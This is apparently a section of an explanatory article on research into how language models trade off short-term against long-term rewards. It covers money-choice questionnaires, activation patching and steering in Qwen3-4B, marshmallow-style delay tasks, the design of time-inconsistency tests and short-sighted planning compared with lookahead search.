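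Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by applying a simple rule, "under 10 years means short-term", rather than reasoning about the deadline. But the later payment arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. Better evidence for their view is that smaller Claude models became sensitive to order at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time.

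### Where the choice arises inside a model

The same researchers looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determine such choices. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the choice changes. If it does, that component causally influences the choice.

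Patching and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network. Within this range, the attention component of layer 24, which moves information between tokens, had one of the largest effects. In the same layers, the activations for stated time horizons formed groups ordered from seconds to centuries. Just before the model began its answer, the activations instead formed two groups, one for the short-term choice and one for the long-term choice.

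To change the model's choices, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. Stronger steering made the model's writing worse. A simple classifier read the preference most accurately from layer 26, where it was right 99.2% of the time, but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, so the layer where information is easiest to read is not necessarily the best place to change behaviour.

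These experiments support the claim that the identified layers influence choices between short-term and long-term options. They provide less support for a dedicated time-preference mechanism, because the region is large and a classifier could also use it to detect accumulated errors in a chain of mathematical reasoning with about 95% accuracy. The experiments also do not identify a discount schedule. The model represented time in a graded way but still chose by position when it had to meet a deadline.

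### What answers about money can show

A language model that answers these questions receives no money, so it has no incentive to choose as it would if the rewards were real. Its training text contains many examples of people choosing between sums of money, as well as research on hyperbolic discounting, so if its answers follow a hyperbolic curve, it may be imitating human choices. The curve cannot come directly from the discount factor used in training, since γ = 1 gives no reason to prefer early rewards.

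An experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues shows how a model can follow a familiar story about recovery from addiction. They told Qwen3-8B to answer a 27-question questionnaire as a heroin user and to write out its reasoning. It chose the later sum in 22 of the questions, explaining that waiting would help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 immediately. By contrast, heroin patients in the human study behind the questionnaire were more impatient than other people.

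Choices about money also depend on interest rates, as in Miller and Yampolskiy's borrowing example. In the main test of *EconEvals* (2025), a model chooses for a user between $100 now and another sum after a delay of one month to five years. As a check, further tests require the model to apply a stated interest rate. If it fails, it may be bad at the calculation, and its choices in the main test are then weak evidence of a preference. Even if it succeeds, it may still be estimating what the user would want.

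A model's discount factor can also be inferred without asking it about dated sums. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) puts models in a simulated job search, where a patient agent turns down poor offers and waits for better ones, and the offers a model accepts and rejects imply its discount factor. The models chose less consistently in this task than when dividing money with someone else.

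### Asking again as the date approaches

To find out whether a model abandons its plans, researchers have to offer it the choice again when the earlier date arrives. Even a perfect hyperbolic fit does not show that it does. Drouhin makes the same criticism of experiments on people.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a partial test of time inconsistency. The model first chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and then between the same rewards with both dates moved far into the future. Choosing the smaller reward in the first case and the larger one in the second counts as hyperbolic discounting. Because the model answers both questions from the same point in time, the test measures the shape of its discount curve but not whether it would change its choice as the dates approached.

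The questions in *Sparks of Rationality* include pairs of choices such as $10 today or $12 in two weeks, and $10 in four weeks or $12 in six. The fitted surface uses only the gap between the two dates in each choice, which is two weeks in both cases, so it cannot show whether models treat the two choices differently.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could take 1 point and stop, or wait for 2 points at the end. Across eight models and 84,540 runs, the models took the early point in about 17% of runs. In roughly a third of those runs, they took it at the first step.

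Discounting cannot explain the rest. In this task the smaller reward is always available, while the larger one gets closer at every step. Let w(k) be the weight on a reward k steps away under any sliding schedule whose weights do not rise with delay. An agent waits at the start if 2w(20) > w(0). At every later step the remaining delay k is shorter, so 2w(k) is at least as large as 2w(20) and the agent should keep waiting. An agent with such a schedule should therefore either take the point immediately or wait until the end.

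The models often seem to have given in because of the roles they were playing. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran the same task 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. The model took the early point in 24.1% of runs, and its odds of doing so at any step were about 66 times as high when it played a child as when it played an adult. When the prompts specified neither an age nor a liking for sweets, it waited to the end in nearly every run.

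A proper reversal test would need the smaller reward to start out in the future too. A model could choose between $10 in four weeks and $12 in six, be told that four weeks have passed, and choose again. If its first answer were still in the context, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might repeat that answer to be consistent. Without the first answer, it would have no earlier plan to abandon. Running both versions would show how much the record of the earlier choice matters.

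None of these experiments offered a model a commitment device. In the marshmallow task, the model could only choose to wait or to eat. Researchers could test for sophistication as well as inconsistency by letting a model give up a small amount at the start to remove the tempting option. Consistent and naive agents would both decline this offer, so to tell them apart, researchers would also need to test whether the model later changes its mind.

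### Short-sighted preferences and short-sighted planning

The model can read the consequences of each option in the questions about money, but has to work them out in longer tasks. There it may choose badly because it does not look far enough ahead, even if it values late rewards as much as early ones.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by using tasks without discounting. A model, Llama 3.1 8B in the main analysis, had to answer questions by following links through a network of facts, and the part it could explore always contained a correct path. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next link. The first took the link that looked best at each step. The second, beam search, kept several promising paths open but ranked them by the same kind of immediate score. The third simulated a few steps ahead and judged each link by where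 it led.

Accuracy fell quickly with the length of the required path under the first method, and beam search helped only a little. Both methods often began with links that looked good but led to poor outcomes. Lookahead chose these traps less often and recovered more often from early mistakes. All three methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct link, and all three failed when they started with a trap. The first decision therefore accounted for most of the difference between the methods.

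Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. If an agent's scoring rule ranks action A above action B, someone can design an environment where A leads to a total reward of 0 and B to a total of M, however large M is. Beam search fails in the same way if enough high-scoring dead ends push the good path out of the beam. Looking one step ahead solves some problems that no method based on immediate scores can solve, but any fixed lookahead can fail if the reward lies just beyond it.

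The proof concerns agents whose scores ignore later consequences, and Wang and colleagues treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning as such an agent. That assumption is questionable for models that write out the consequences of several options before choosing one, because writing them out is a way of looking ahead.

The paper's own method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose each action, then replans. With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B often did better than GPT-4o using standard step-by-step reasoning. The total reward already counted early and late steps equally, so FLARE did not need to make the model more patient. Raising γ would not have helped the short-sighted agents in these tasks, because they never calculated the later rewards that would have received more weight.
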